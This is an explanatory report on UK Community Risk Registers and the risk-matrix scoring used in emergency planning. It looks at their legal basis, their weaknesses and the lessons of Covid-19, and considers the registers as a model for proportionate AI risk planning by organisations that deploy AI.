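# Community Risk Registers as a model for proportionate AI safety planning by deployers

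## What is a Community Risk Register, and what does UK law require?

A Community Risk Register is a shared record of the emergencies that could strike one area of Great Britain, such as floods, pandemics and long power cuts, with an assessment of the risk of each. The area's police, fire and ambulance services, councils and health bodies must maintain it together under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, the main UK statute on preparing for emergencies, and the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (Contingency Planning) Regulations 2005*, in which ministers set out the detail. The register is meant to help these organisations agree on what could go wrong, so that they plan for the same emergencies and put most of their effort where the risk is greatest. Organisations that use AI must similarly decide how much precaution a given risk deserves, and whether to tell anyone what they decided.

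### Emergencies, responders and forums

The Act repealed civil defence statutes that went back to 1939, and it defines an emergency much more broadly than war. Section 1 covers any event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in a place in the United Kingdom, as well as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare covers only loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption of transport, communications, health services or the supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The definition depends little on the cause, so a software failure that stopped hospitals from treating patients would qualify, just as a storm would, if it threatened serious damage.

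Section 2(2) of the Act narrows this with a second test. An organisation's planning duties apply only to an emergency that would be likely to seriously obstruct its work, or one that it would want to act on but could not without redeploying or acquiring resources. A house fire is a catastrophe for the household, but it falls outside these planning duties because it is routine work for the fire service.

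Schedule 1 to the Act lists the organisations concerned in two categories. Category 1 responders are at the core of emergency response and have the full set of duties. They include police chiefs, fire and rescue authorities, councils, NHS bodies and the Environment Agency. Category 2 responders include utility companies, telephone networks, railway, airport and harbour operators, and the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety. They have the lighter duties of co-operating with Category 1 responders and sharing information.

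A Local Resilience Forum is the partnership in which these bodies work together in one police area of England or Wales, with London counting as a single area. Regulation 4 of the 2005 Regulations requires a meeting for chief officers at least once every six months, and Category 1 responders must attend or have another responder represent them, so far as is reasonably practicable. North Northamptonshire Council's *Community Risk Register* page explains that the county's forum exists so that its members co-ordinate properly, and that the members themselves respond to emergencies. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a call for views from the government department that oversees the Act, describes forums as "not a legal entity" and without powers to direct their members. A police force that ignored its forum's plan would therefore not be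 disobeying an order, but it might well be breaching its own duty to co-operate. Members fund forums from their own budgets, with some limited central funding, so the amount varies by area.

### Assessing, sharing, planning and publishing

The duties to compile and publish a register fall on each Category 1 responder, not on the forum, and they come from separate provisions with different conditions. Official documents tend to run these duties together. For example, *Police risk and resilience* (2016), a government briefing for election candidates, wrongly says that the forum has a duty "to compile and publish" a register. The Category 1 responders, not the forum, also own the finished register collectively, according to the Cabinet Office's *Local responder risk assessment duty* (2012), a chapter of the statutory guidance on the Act.

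Section 2(1)(a) and (b) of the Act requires each Category 1 responder to assess "from time to time" the risk of an emergency occurring and the risk that an emergency will make it necessary or expedient for that responder to act. A county council, for example, must consider both whether a river will flood and what the council would have to do if it did. The Act sets no interval for these assessments, but the Cabinet Office's guidance recommends a review each year, when central government issues new risk information.

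Under regulation 14 of the 2005 Regulations, a minister can send responders guidance, which they must take into account, or a finished assessment, which they must adopt. Under the 2012 guidance, central government determines the likelihood of malicious threats such as terrorism, and responders may not substitute their own estimates. For hazards such as coastal flooding or industrial accidents, it supplies a generic likelihood, which responders can depart from where local conditions justify it. Responders can also avoid duplicating work by having one body lead on each risk.

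Regulation 15 of the 2005 Regulations requires Category 1 responders in an area to co-operate in keeping a shared register of the assessments each has made under section 2(1)(a). They must also tell one another about those assessments and have regard to the register whenever they assess risk again. Regulation 16 requires them to give copies to responders in neighbouring areas and to the government. Neither regulation requires them to show the register to the public. The register collects assessments of whether an emergency will occur. It need not include each responder's assessment, made under section 2(1)(b), of what the emergency would require of it.

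Under section 2(1)(c) and (d) of the Act, a Category 1 responder must maintain plans for keeping its own services going through an emergency, so far as is reasonably practicable, and for using its powers to prevent an emergency, reduce its effects or otherwise deal with it. After an assessment, it must consider whether those plans need changing. The 2005 Regulations also require a procedure for deciding that an emergency has occurred, which must identify who decides, and provision for exercises and staff training. A single plan can cover many risks, and the Cabinet Office's guidance favours this because evacuated people need shelter whether the cause was a flood or a gas leak.

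The duty to publish is limited. Section 2(1)(f) of the Act requires each Category 1 responder to arrange publication of "all or part" of its assessments and plans, but only "in so far as publication is necessary or desirable" for preventing an emergency, reducing its effects or enabling other action in connection with it. Regulation 27 of the 2005 Regulations adds that responders must have regard to the importance of not alarming the public unnecessarily. The purpose of publication is therefore practical, such as helping residents of a flood plain decide to move their valuables upstairs. Section 2(1)(f) gives the public no general right to see how responders judged the risk, although the Cabinet Office notes that anyone may request the register, or an individual assessment, under freedom of information law, subject to its exemptions.

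Under the same guidance, responders can comply by publishing part of a plan, as long as that part includes a summary of the risk assessment on which the plan is based. An area could therefore, in principle, meet every legal requirement and keep its Community Risk Register private. In practice areas do publish their registers, and one passage in the guidance mistakenly describes the register as something responders have a duty to publish, so the belief that the law requires it is understandable.

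### Where proportionality comes from

Proportionality is the principle that the effort spent on assessing, planning for and guarding against a risk should match the size of that risk. It is the main attraction of the system as a model for other fields, but it is missing from the provisions that create the duties. The word "proportionate" does not appear in Part 1 of the Act, which governs local planning. The nearest phrase is in Part 2, which lets ministers make temporary emergency laws if they are satisfied that the effect of those laws is in "due proportion" to the emergency. That test restrains government power rather than setting how much planning a risk deserves. The parts of the 2005 Regulations on assessment, planning and publication do not use the word "proportionate" either. Regulation 19 requires only that a responder "have regard to" its risk assessments when it plans.

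The principle of proportionality comes from the Cabinet Office's guidance. According to its opening paragraph, the first purpose of assessment is an accurate and shared understanding of risk, so that planning is "proportionate to the risks". A later paragraph adds that the effort responders put into assessing any risk should, as far as possible, be proportionate to its potential severity. The March 2012 version is still current and available on the Cabinet Office's *Emergency preparedness* page.

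Section 3 of the Act obliges responders only to have regard to the guidance, so a responder that considered the principle and then, for stated reasons, did little planning for a serious risk might well have complied. The Act has some rough proportionality of its own in qualifiers such as the resources test in section 2(2) and the words "reasonably practicable". These determine whether a duty applies and how far it extends, but they do not tie the amount of planning to the size of the risk. That link depends on the method responders use to score risks and sort them into bands, which is also a matter of guidance.

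### What the duties leave out

Responders can withhold a good deal of sensitive information, which the 2005 Regulations define as material whose disclosure to the public would be likely to harm national security, public safety or any person's commercial interests, along with some kinds of personal data. A Category 1 responder can leave such material out of the register it shares with other responders if it reasonably believes that telling them would harm national security or breach confidentiality. Without consent, it generally may not publish sensitive information that it received under the Regulations. However, it may publish commercial or personal information without consent if the public interest outweighs the interests of the person concerned, after telling that person of its intention and its reasons. A company's commercial objection can therefore delay publication and make it harder,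 but does not automatically prevent it.

The larger gap concerns prevention. According to the Cabinet Office's guidance, the Act requires Category 1 responders to make emergency plans but not to make any threat or hazard less likely, which is "outside its scope". Risk treatment, which means deciding which risks are unacceptably high and then reducing them, is only recommended good practice, partly because it could place a heavy burden on responders. The guidance slightly overstates the gap, because section 2(1)(d) of the Act does require responders to plan how they would use their existing functions to prevent an emergency once one is likely. A council must therefore be ready to act when a river is rising, but it does not have to build a flood wall. Section 5 goes further and allows a minister to order responders to perform particular functions to prevent an emergency, though both Houses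 of Parliament must first approve the order.

A register describes risks, and an organisation can keep an excellent one without reducing any of them. Reducing them takes safeguards, which are anything that lowers the chance or the harm of a failure. This distinction will matter for AI, where much of what people want from a register is a lower chance of failure.

The duties also exclude some dangers that other law already covers. Regulation 12 of the 2005 Regulations exempts major accidents at chemical sites and pipelines, and radiation emergencies, where dedicated safety regulations apply to them.

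### The rest of the UK, and enforcement

Wales has Local Resilience Forums like England's. Scotland has much the same duties, but its partnerships are larger and are called Regional Resilience Partnerships. Ready Scotland's *Duty to assess risk*, the Scottish guidance, calls for responders to work through these partnerships and produce two documents: a Risk and Preparedness Assessment, which they send to the Scottish Government every year and share with neighbouring responders, and a public Community Risk Register. Scotland therefore explicitly separates the working assessment from the public version, a distinction that is largely unstated in England.

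Northern Ireland has no Community Risk Registers under the Act because regulations 4 and 15 to 17 of the 2005 Regulations do not extend there. Only a limited number of organisations there have duties under Part 1, and the Cabinet Office explains that they carry out individual assessments and co-operate where appropriate.

Enforcement is mostly left to ministers and other responders. Under section 9 of the Act, a minister can require a responder to report what it has done to comply or explain why it has done nothing. Section 10 allows a minister, or any Category 1 or Category 2 responder, to take a responder that fails to comply to the High Court, or in Scotland to the Court of Session, and the court can make whatever order it thinks appropriate. Parallel sections cover Scotland and, in the current version of the Act, Wales. Section 10 does not include members of the public among those who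 may sue. Part 1, as Parliament passed it, creates no inspectorate and no fines, so the bodies best placed to bring a case are other responders, which sit on the same forum as the body at fault and need its help in emergencies.

### A published register

The Northumbria Local Resilience Forum's *Northumbria Community Risk Register* is a fair example of what residents can see. It covers Northumberland, Newcastle, Gateshead, North and South Tyneside and Sunderland. Northumbria Healthcare (2025), the local NHS trust, announced a new edition in April 2025. The forum treats the register as a live document and warns on the cover that the reader's copy may be out of date.

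The register has entries for nine main risks: flooding, adverse weather, human disease, industrial accidents and pollution, animal disease, wildfires, cyber attacks, malicious attacks and the failure of utilities. A shorter section on new and emerging risks covers industrial action, public disorder and lithium-ion batteries. Most of the main entries describe the consequences first, then what responders are doing, then what residents can do. The flooding entry is much more detailed than the cyber entry. It names nineteen places with volunteer flood warden groups, explains the difference between a flood alert and a flood warning, and advises people to buy sandbags early because there will be no time during the emergency. The cyber entry warns that an attack on the NHS could cause deaths, but the measures it describes are general plans and encouragement to local organisations to have cyber strategies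 "where possible". It advises residents not to reuse passwords. No entry identifies a computer system or supplier on which several local services depend.

The Northumbria entries also carry no likelihood or impact scores. A resident can learn that responders take wildfire seriously, but not whether they rate it above or below a cyber attack. This is partly deliberate. EPC Resilience's *Statutory Duties Relating to Risk*, a page from a body that trains local risk assessors, argues that registers are for warning and informing the public, and that responders should write them for that purpose and not just to satisfy a legal duty. The Gwent Local Resilience Forum's *Community Risk Register* (2026), for the area around Newport in Wales, likewise pairs its account of the main risks with advice on how households and businesses can prepare. A register of this kind may be very good at getting people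 to prepare, but it gives them almost no way to judge whether the responders' own plans are proportionate to the risks.

### From responders to deployers

Applying the model to AI means deciding who would hold the duty. A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or system and supplies it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. A hospital that buys software to decide which scans a doctor should read first is a deployer, and the company that built the software is a developer. A firm that builds a system and also runs its own services on it is both. The developer usually knows more about how the system was built and tested, while the deployer usually knows more about who depends on it and what happens to them when it goes wrong. Category 1 responders are in roughly the deployer's position, because they did not create the river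 or the chemical plant, but they know the area around it and have to respond to a flood or an accident.

Some deployers are already Category 1 responders, since the category includes councils, police forces and hospitals. Their existing duties would cover an AI failure only if it threatened serious damage of the kinds the Act lists and also passed the resources test. A hospital-wide failure might qualify. A system that wrongly refused housing support to a few hundred people probably would not, however badly it hurt them, if the council could fix the problem with its existing staff.

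A new duty could fill that gap, perhaps by requiring each deployer to assess how its AI systems could fail, place each risk in a tier (such as low, medium or high) with a set level of safeguards, and publish some of the results. Deployers might then match their safeguards to the risks, or they might produce tidy documents that hide concentrated risks, meaning those whose harm falls mainly on a small group or that come from one source many organisations share. Could a duty like the one on Category 1 responders work for AI deployers, and which of those results would it produce?

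## How does a risk score decide how much planning a risk gets?

Responders score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact. They look up the two scores on a risk matrix, a grid that gives a combined rating of low, medium, high or very high. The Cabinet Office's 2012 guidance recommends a level of planning for each rating.

### The six steps

Under the guidance, responders reach those ratings, and act on them, in six steps:

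1. To set the context, a working group of emergency planners describes the area, including who lives there, who is especially vulnerable, how transport and utilities run through it and where the hazardous sites are. The group also agrees how it will rate risks before it has any to rate.
2. In the hazard review, each Category 1 responder lists the hazards that could cause an emergency in its area within five years. The Local Resilience Forum settles on one list and picks a lead assessor for each hazard.
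3. In the risk analysis, the lead assessor scores the likelihood and impact of the hazard and records the reasoning.
4. In the risk evaluation, the working group compares the assessments, plots them on the matrix and enters them in the Community Risk Register. The forum can then amend the result.
5. For risk treatment, which is optional, the forum compares what each risk would demand with the plans, equipment and trained people already available. It then sets priorities for closing the gaps.
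6. Responders keep the risks under review and update the register when circumstances or their own capabilities change.

Assessors make most of their judgements during the risk analysis. The assessor must first define a specific outcome, such as a flood of a given size, because small floods are much more likely than large ones. The assessor then adjusts central government's generic likelihood for the hazard. That figure is the highest likelihood that government experts think any area could face for the scenario, so the assessor can use local knowledge to lower it but should not raise it.

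The classified national assessment behind such figures went only to police forces, which had instructions to share it with their forums. The UK government's *Government Response to the Public Consultation on the Revised Guidance* reports that nine of the 57 respondents were unhappy with this arrangement, and notes a perception that the police were "over-protective" of the document. Some assessors may therefore have scored risks without the best evidence available.

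### Likelihood and impact

The 2012 scale gives the chance of an event over five years, and each score starts at ten times the likelihood of the one below. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the public version of its classified assessment, has narrower bands, each starting at five times the likelihood of the one below. Its top band starts at only 25% because all the events in the national assessment are relatively unlikely.

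| Score | 2012 label | 2012 guidance | 2025 national register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | over 0.005% | under 0.2% |
| 2 | Rare | over 0.05% | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | Unlikely | over 0.5% | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | Possible | over 5% | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Probable | over 50% | over 25% |

Local registers now use the new bands. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) applies them and renames the tiers low, moderate, severe and critical. Hillingdon Resilience Forum's *Hillingdon Multi-Agency Community Risk Register* (2025), for a borough in west London, also applies them but keeps the six steps and the 2012 definitions of the four ratings. The procedure is therefore almost the same as before, except for the numbers that go into it.

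The government is now revising its guidance more widely. The inquiry into London's 2017 Grenfell Tower fire called the existing guidance too long and partly out of date. By the time of the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), officials had told responders which documents they planned to update, merge or withdraw, but had not yet replaced the 2012 chapter. Hillingdon's register also refers to newer scoring guidance on ResilienceDirect, a secure network for responders, so residents cannot easily check the current rules in full.

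The new bands can change a score even when the risk is the same. An event with a 0.1% chance over five years scores 2 on the 2012 scale and 1 on the new one. The score also depends on the period the bands cover. The national bands cover five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious attacks. Hillingdon's table applies the same percentages to a single year, although its description of the process refers to five years. An event with a 6% chance each year has about a 27% chance of happening at least once in five years, so it would score 4 if the bands cover one year and 5 if they cover five.

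The 2012 guidance scores impact as insignificant (1), minor (2), moderate (3), significant (4) or catastrophic (5). The scores cover health, social disruption, the economy and the environment. A significant event might displace 100 to 500 people for more than a week. A catastrophic one might displace more than 500 for a long time and leave the community unable to function without a lot of help. Events that score 1 or 2 will probably fall below the legal threshold for an emergency, so responders may have no duty to plan for them.

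The guidance is vaguer about deaths, with phrases such as "multiple fatalities". LLR Prepared's *Community Risk Register Manual* (2018), from the forum for Leicester, Leicestershire and Rutland, defines 51 to 100 deaths as moderate, 101 to 1,000 as significant and more than 1,000 as catastrophic. The two lower levels are both for fewer than 10 deaths, so 10 to 50 deaths have no level. The top level has no upper limit, so an event that kills 1,100 people gets the same score as one that kills 50,000.

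Assessors must also merge the different kinds of harm into one score. Hillingdon's forum combines the scores from each category, while under the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the result depends on the most severe consequences. If Hillingdon's forum averages the scores, a risk that is disastrous in one category and harmless in the others will get a middling score.

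### From scores to ratings

LLR Prepared's manual reproduces the standard matrix, with likelihood scores along the top and impact scores down the side:

| Impact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Medium | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| 4 | Medium | High | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| 3 | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
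| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Impact affects the rating more than likelihood does. A minor event is rated medium at most, however likely it is, while a catastrophic event is rated very high if its likelihood score is 2 or more.

Under the 2012 definitions, very high risks need immediate attention. Responders should have joint plans, exercises and training for them and monitor them regularly. They should also consider writing a plan specific to the risk, but the guidance does not require one. High risks need at least generic joint planning, along with exercises and training. Responders should consider ways to reduce or eliminate both very high and high risks. They should monitor medium risks and consider managing them under generic arrangements. Low risks need only normal or generic arrangements and minimal monitoring.

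The guidance also contains a numbering error. Paragraph 4.53 gives "Unlikely" the number 2, but the scale numbers it 3 and uses 2 for "Rare". The paragraph explains that an event with this likelihood and a catastrophic impact rates very high, so a reader cannot tell whether the top tier starts at a 0.05% chance or a 0.5% chance. LLR Prepared's matrix follows the number rather than the word. The guidance's own sample register rates an "unlikely" and "significant" chemical release as high, which fits that matrix only if "Unlikely" means 2. If it means 3, the release would rate very high, one tier up.

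### The flood example

The guidance includes an example assessment of river flooding in an imaginary area. A 10-square-mile flood is probable (5) and its impact is significant (4), so it rates very high. A 50-square-mile flood would have a catastrophic impact (5), but its likelihood is negligible (1), so it rates medium. Responders would consider a specific plan for the smaller flood, while the larger one might get only monitoring and generic arrangements.

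This makes some sense, because the smaller flood has a better than even chance of happening within five years, the larger one has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance, and many preparations for the first would help with the second. But a flood covering five times the area may need far more vehicles, shelters and outside help than a plan for the smaller flood provides.

The sample register in the same guidance lists only the 10-square-mile flood. The guidance lets assessors record several outcomes for a hazard and lets the forum put only a few of them in the register. Someone who read only the register would not know that the assessor had considered a catastrophic flood.

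### From ratings to work

Under the guidance, a risk's priority in the work programme depends on the gap in responders' capabilities as well as the size of the risk. In the sample register, a flood and a motorway accident both rate very high, but the flood has priority 2 and the accident priority 3. A chemical release that rates only high also has priority 3.

The LLR Prepared forum sorts the cells of its risk matrix into priority one, priority two and other risks. Every priority one risk gets a treatment plan. A priority two risk either has its own plan or shares one with a priority one risk that has similar consequences. The forum accepts the other risks because it judges that its resources would do more good elsewhere. Planners then look at the plans, training, people and equipment for each risk and grade it red, amber or green. Red risks need action within 12 months, amber risks need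 action in 12 to 24 months, and green risks need no further action. If the forum lacks the resources to meet those deadlines, it sets the order partly by each risk's position on the matrix, giving extra weight to impact.

This is a usable form of proportionality because the rating and the state of preparation together set a deadline. The rating alone is a poor guide to how much work remains, because a very high risk with good plans may need less new work than a high risk with no plans.

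Ratings can also affect how often responders review a risk. In Hillingdon's register, most high and very high risks are due for review after one year, and most medium and low risks after two years.

### Do higher ratings mean bigger risks?

Tiers can make planning proportionate only if a higher rating usually means a bigger risk. The guidance defines risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, so a fair test is to compare ratings with expected loss, which is the chance of an event multiplied by the harm it would do.

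The matrix can give a higher rating to the risk with fewer expected deaths. In an invented example that counts only deaths, the first risk has a 6% chance over five years of killing 100 people, which is 6 expected deaths. The second has a 0.04% chance over the same period of killing 50,000 people, which is 20 expected deaths. On the 2012 likelihood scale and LLR Prepared's bands for deaths, the first risk scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, so it rates high. The second scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so it rates medium.

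Newer practice is slightly better. The two invented risks would keep their scores under the 2025 bands, but Hillingdon's forum gives a high rating to a civil nuclear accident, which scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The forum would probably give the two invented risks the same rating, even though one has more than three times the expected deaths of the other.

The matrix can also overrate catastrophes. An event with a 0.06% chance of killing 2,000 people (also invented) has 1.2 expected deaths, but it scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact on the 2012 scale and rates very high, above the risk with 6 expected deaths. A catastrophic event's rating jumps straight from medium to very high when its likelihood passes 0.05%, and responders can rarely estimate the chance of such an event precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that threshold.

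Changing the colours on the grid would not solve this. With LLR Prepared's bands, risks that score 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact have between about 2.5 and 50 expected deaths. Those that score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact have at least 0.05, with no upper limit. Because the ranges overlap, any choice of ratings for those two cells will put some pairs of risks in the wrong order or fail to separate them.

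A forum can reasonably base its planning on more than expected deaths. It might rightly spend more on the smaller risk if a plan would save more lives there. To decide that, the forum would have to judge what planning can achieve, which neither score measures.

The best-known criticism of these grids is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox noted that organisations used matrices for everything from terrorism to highway construction, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions. He showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two. Where the most severe events are also the least frequent, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones. This matters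 to emergency planners because many hazards follow that pattern; large floods, for example, are rarer than small ones.

Cox also worked out the conditions a matrix must meet to be consistent with the underlying numbers. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains them for non-mathematicians. One very modest condition is that every risk in the top tier should be bigger than every risk in the bottom tier. LLR Prepared's scales can fail even this condition if only deaths count. A 60% chance of nine deaths, or 5.4 expected deaths, could rate low, while the 0.06% chance of 2,000 deaths, or 1.2 expected deaths, rates very high.

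Later work has mostly extended the criticism. Cox (2009), in *Limitations of Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices*, gave the subject a chapter because matrices had become so common in important decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats his example of a matrix from an American military standard that ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order, and favours quantitative methods. Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, lists other uses of matrices, including justifying a proposal and showing that a control has worked. The last use is especially suspect because anyone can move a risk down a tier on paper after adding a safeguard, without any evidence that the safeguard works.

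### What a matrix is good for

Defenders of matrices accept much of this. The risk practitioner Talbot (2018) agrees that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. He values them because they keep a workshop on track, bring some consistency to priorities, and start a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. He replies to critics that a poorly defined matrix, taken in isolation from its inputs, does not reflect real-world results, just as a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose does not reflect how people use the drug.

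Cox used randomly chosen pairs of risks rather than a forum's actual list, and planners can overrule a rating they distrust. But the inputs to a rating are often weak too. In April 2026, Staffordshire Prepared's matrix put water infrastructure failure in the lowest impact band. The national guide published that July raised the same risk to the highest band, after further analysis found much worse effects on essential services. The two scores need not match, because Staffordshire's covers only one county. Even so, anyone who planned from the earlier national score would have prepared for too small an emergency.

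The same scores can also lead to different ratings. In the register for Hillingdon, the borough that contains Heathrow, the loss of satellite navigation and the failure of gas supplies each score 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact, and both are rated high. A large aircraft accident near an airport has the same scores but is rated medium. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the entry does not include one.

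The defence is also weaker for a published register than for a workshop. Planners who argued over a rating know how uncertain it was, but a resident sees only the result. A likelihood estimate and a range of possible harm would be more useful than a colour. The National Fire Chiefs Council's *Risk Analysis* guidance encourages practitioners to understand the limitations of their methods. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws lessons from a review of the national assessment, recommends building scenarios to explore uncertainty. Forums could follow both pieces of advice and still use the matrix to organise meetings.

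### Risks that stay off the matrix

Responders leave some risks out without rating them. Paragraph 4.39 of the 2012 guidance says that events with a low likelihood and a high impact, such as an asteroid strike, "will not score highly", which implies that responders cannot justify planning for them. It adds that responders should not exclude every such event, and should judge carefully how unlikely an event must be before they leave it out. It sets no threshold, although the likelihood scale starts at a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years. The claim about scores is too sweeping, since a catastrophic event with only a 1 in 1,000 chance rates very high on LLR Prepared's matrix.

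The same paragraph recommends keeping a list of excluded risks as an appendix to the Community Risk Register, with the reason for each exclusion. This may be the most useful idea in the guidance for anyone who worries that a register will hide something. The list takes little work and lets outsiders challenge the decision to exclude a risk. However, the public would see it only if responders chose to publish that part of the register, and Hillingdon's 2025 register has no such appendix.

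National assessors make similar exclusions before local responders start work. For each risk, they score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. According to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a steering group considering a new risk asks whether the proposed scenario has consequences that no other scenario covers, and whether it is much more likely than existing scenarios with similar consequences. These tests keep the list short and suit planning for consequences that several risks share, but the choice of scenario can matter as much as the score, as it did for pandemics.

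Slow-moving problems are also missing from the matrix. The national method scores acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. It assesses chronic risks, such as climate change and the evolving impact of AI, through a separate process, although officials must show how chronic risks could worsen acute ones. Hillingdon's register ends with a list of chronic risks that includes AI and dependence on a few large technology companies. Each has a short description but no lead assessor, review date or score. Without a score, it has no rating that could prompt a plan.

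## Have UK risk registers led to plans that match the risks?

UK risk registers have led to plans, but the most important one, for a pandemic, did not fit Covid-19. Before 2020, the UK government put a pandemic in the top tier of its national risk assessment and prepared for influenza. Covid-19 exposed faults in the assessment, the plans, and how officials used the lessons of earlier exercises. The pandemic is the best test of the system so far, mainly because a public inquiry has examined it in detail. Most emergencies get much less scrutiny, and there may be nothing to investigate when a plan works well.

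A register can fail to produce suitable plans for several reasons. Assessors may miss a risk or score it wrongly. Planners may do too little about a correctly scored risk, or prepare for the wrong thing. Or a sensible plan may lack the money, staff or exercises needed to make it usable. The remedy depends on which of these happened, because a better scoring method does not help a council that cannot afford an emergency planner.

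### What officials expected before 2020

In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023), the opening speaker recalled Roger Hargreaves telling peers that governments across the world regarded the UK's national risk assessment as a gold standard. Hargreaves ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit then in charge of emergency planning. Officials expected any pandemic to be influenza, and peers had also heard that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. By the time of the debate, in January 2023, the speaker put the deaths at some 211,000, more than 2,000 times as many.

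That comparison is slightly unfair to the assessors. The Covid-19 Inquiry found that the risk assessments contained no scenario for a coronavirus pandemic, so the figure of 100 deaths probably described a much smaller outbreak. The assessors' mistake was mostly that they had not considered such a pandemic. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* quotes the Inquiry's finding that one was foreseeable after the recent outbreaks of SARS and MERS, which are also coronavirus diseases. The Inquiry called the missing scenario a "fundamental error" by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat.

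Local responders start from the national scenarios, so the error could carry over into a Community Risk Register. Even if all 100 deaths had happened in England and Wales, each of the 42 forums there would have had roughly two or three in its area if the deaths were evenly split. On LLR Prepared's scale, that would put a coronavirus in one of the two lowest impact levels, probably below the legal threshold for an emergency. If only deaths counted, a forum that trusted the national figure would have had little reason to plan for a coronavirus.

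A forum could in principle have caught the mistake, since each Category 1 responder has its own duty to assess risk. But its planners would have had to add a scenario that national experts had left out, and some responders already complained that the police were reluctant to share the classified assessment. An error in the national assessment could therefore reach every local register. Deployers would face a similar problem if they all copied their risk estimates from one developer.

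### Why the pandemic plans fell short

The government planned for the pandemic it expected. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024) accompanied the Inquiry's first report in July. In it, the chair, Baroness Hallett, accepted that officials had long considered, written about and planned for an influenza pandemic, but she concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS trusts, summarised five flaws that the Inquiry found in the approach to risk:

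- Officials relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza.
- They planned to deal with the impact of the disease rather than prevent its spread.
- They gave too little thought to how one risk could set off others.
- They did not appreciate long-term risks and the effects on vulnerable people.
- They did not connect the assessment of risk closely enough to the strategy and plan for dealing with it.

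Only some of these are errors of assessment. Neglecting prevention was a choice about what to plan, and it could have led to many deaths in an influenza pandemic too. If assessors had added a coronavirus to the register and given it the highest rating, planners might just have written a second plan for coping with large numbers of sick people. A rating can help planners decide how much effort a risk deserves, but not whether to put that effort into hospital beds or into slowing infection.

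A single worst-case scenario can also distort decisions after an emergency has started. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the Inquiry criticised the government's reliance on such scenarios, which required the NHS to plan for the deaths of 2% of those infected. Mark Sedwill, the country's most senior civil servant when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that the government acted slowly in the early days partly because it was too focused on how likely the worst case was. Officials had built the scenario to guide preparation, but it became a subject of debate while the virus was spreading.

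Lack of exercises is a weaker explanation. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* includes a timeline of key exercises from 2003 to 2018, so officials had plenty of practice, but the Inquiry criticised them for not learning enough from it. Lack of resources probably did contribute. Hallett noted that public services, especially health and social care, were running close to or beyond capacity in normal times, and a plan for a surge in patients depends on having room for them.

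The wrong scenario explains why the UK prepared for influenza, but not why the plans neglected prevention or why officials failed to act on what exercises had shown. A more accurate register would have helped, but perhaps less than the phrase "the wrong pandemic" suggests. The Inquiry's first report examined central structures, so it is much better evidence about the national assessment than about whether each local register led to a suitable local plan.

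### What the government has changed

According to its *About this module* page, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a new approach to risk assessment that considers a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases. It also recommended that the government abolish the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society and put the Cabinet Office in charge of them. Under the lead department model, the department with day-to-day responsibility for a subject also leads on its emergencies, so the health department leads on pandemics.

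The government has made some progress on risk assessment. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, a Cabinet Office progress report from July 2026, acknowledges that the worst-case pandemic scenario had been based on influenza and says the government's approach now includes all five routes by which a disease can spread. This is sensible because a plan based on routes of transmission can apply to a disease that nobody has identified yet. But the national assessment still has only one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. Officials are reviewing whether to consider several, and will not start applying the results until 2027, at least two and a half years after the Inquiry reported.

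The government kept the lead department model, which the Cabinet Office argues makes accountability clear and leaves each risk with the people who have the most relevant expertise and relationships. In a July 2025 Lords debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan*, a peer objected that the model spreads responsibility so widely that the response is uneven and nobody takes charge in a crisis. Both arguments have some merit. The health department probably does know most about disease, but a pandemic also closes schools and disrupts trade, and one department cannot easily tell the others to prepare for that. The government's compromise is to have independent panels scrutinise its preparations for whole-system emergencies. It ran a pilot in December 2025.

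Officials have also run another pandemic exercise, Exercise Pegasus, which the Cabinet Office describes as the largest in UK history. It involved government departments, the devolved governments and Local Resilience Forums over three main days. The early findings fed into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, and a full report is due this winter. Pegasus should be judged mainly by what officials do with that report, since the Inquiry criticised the failure to learn from exercises.

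The most useful change for local planning may be the Local Capabilities Assessment, in which central government examines what forums could do in an emergency. It began with a pilot in September 2024 on evacuation and shelter, community resilience and local co-ordination. Three further rounds covered areas such as flood response, cyber incidents, water supply and excess deaths. The Cabinet Office reports that the assessment has helped departments find gaps between national and local planning.

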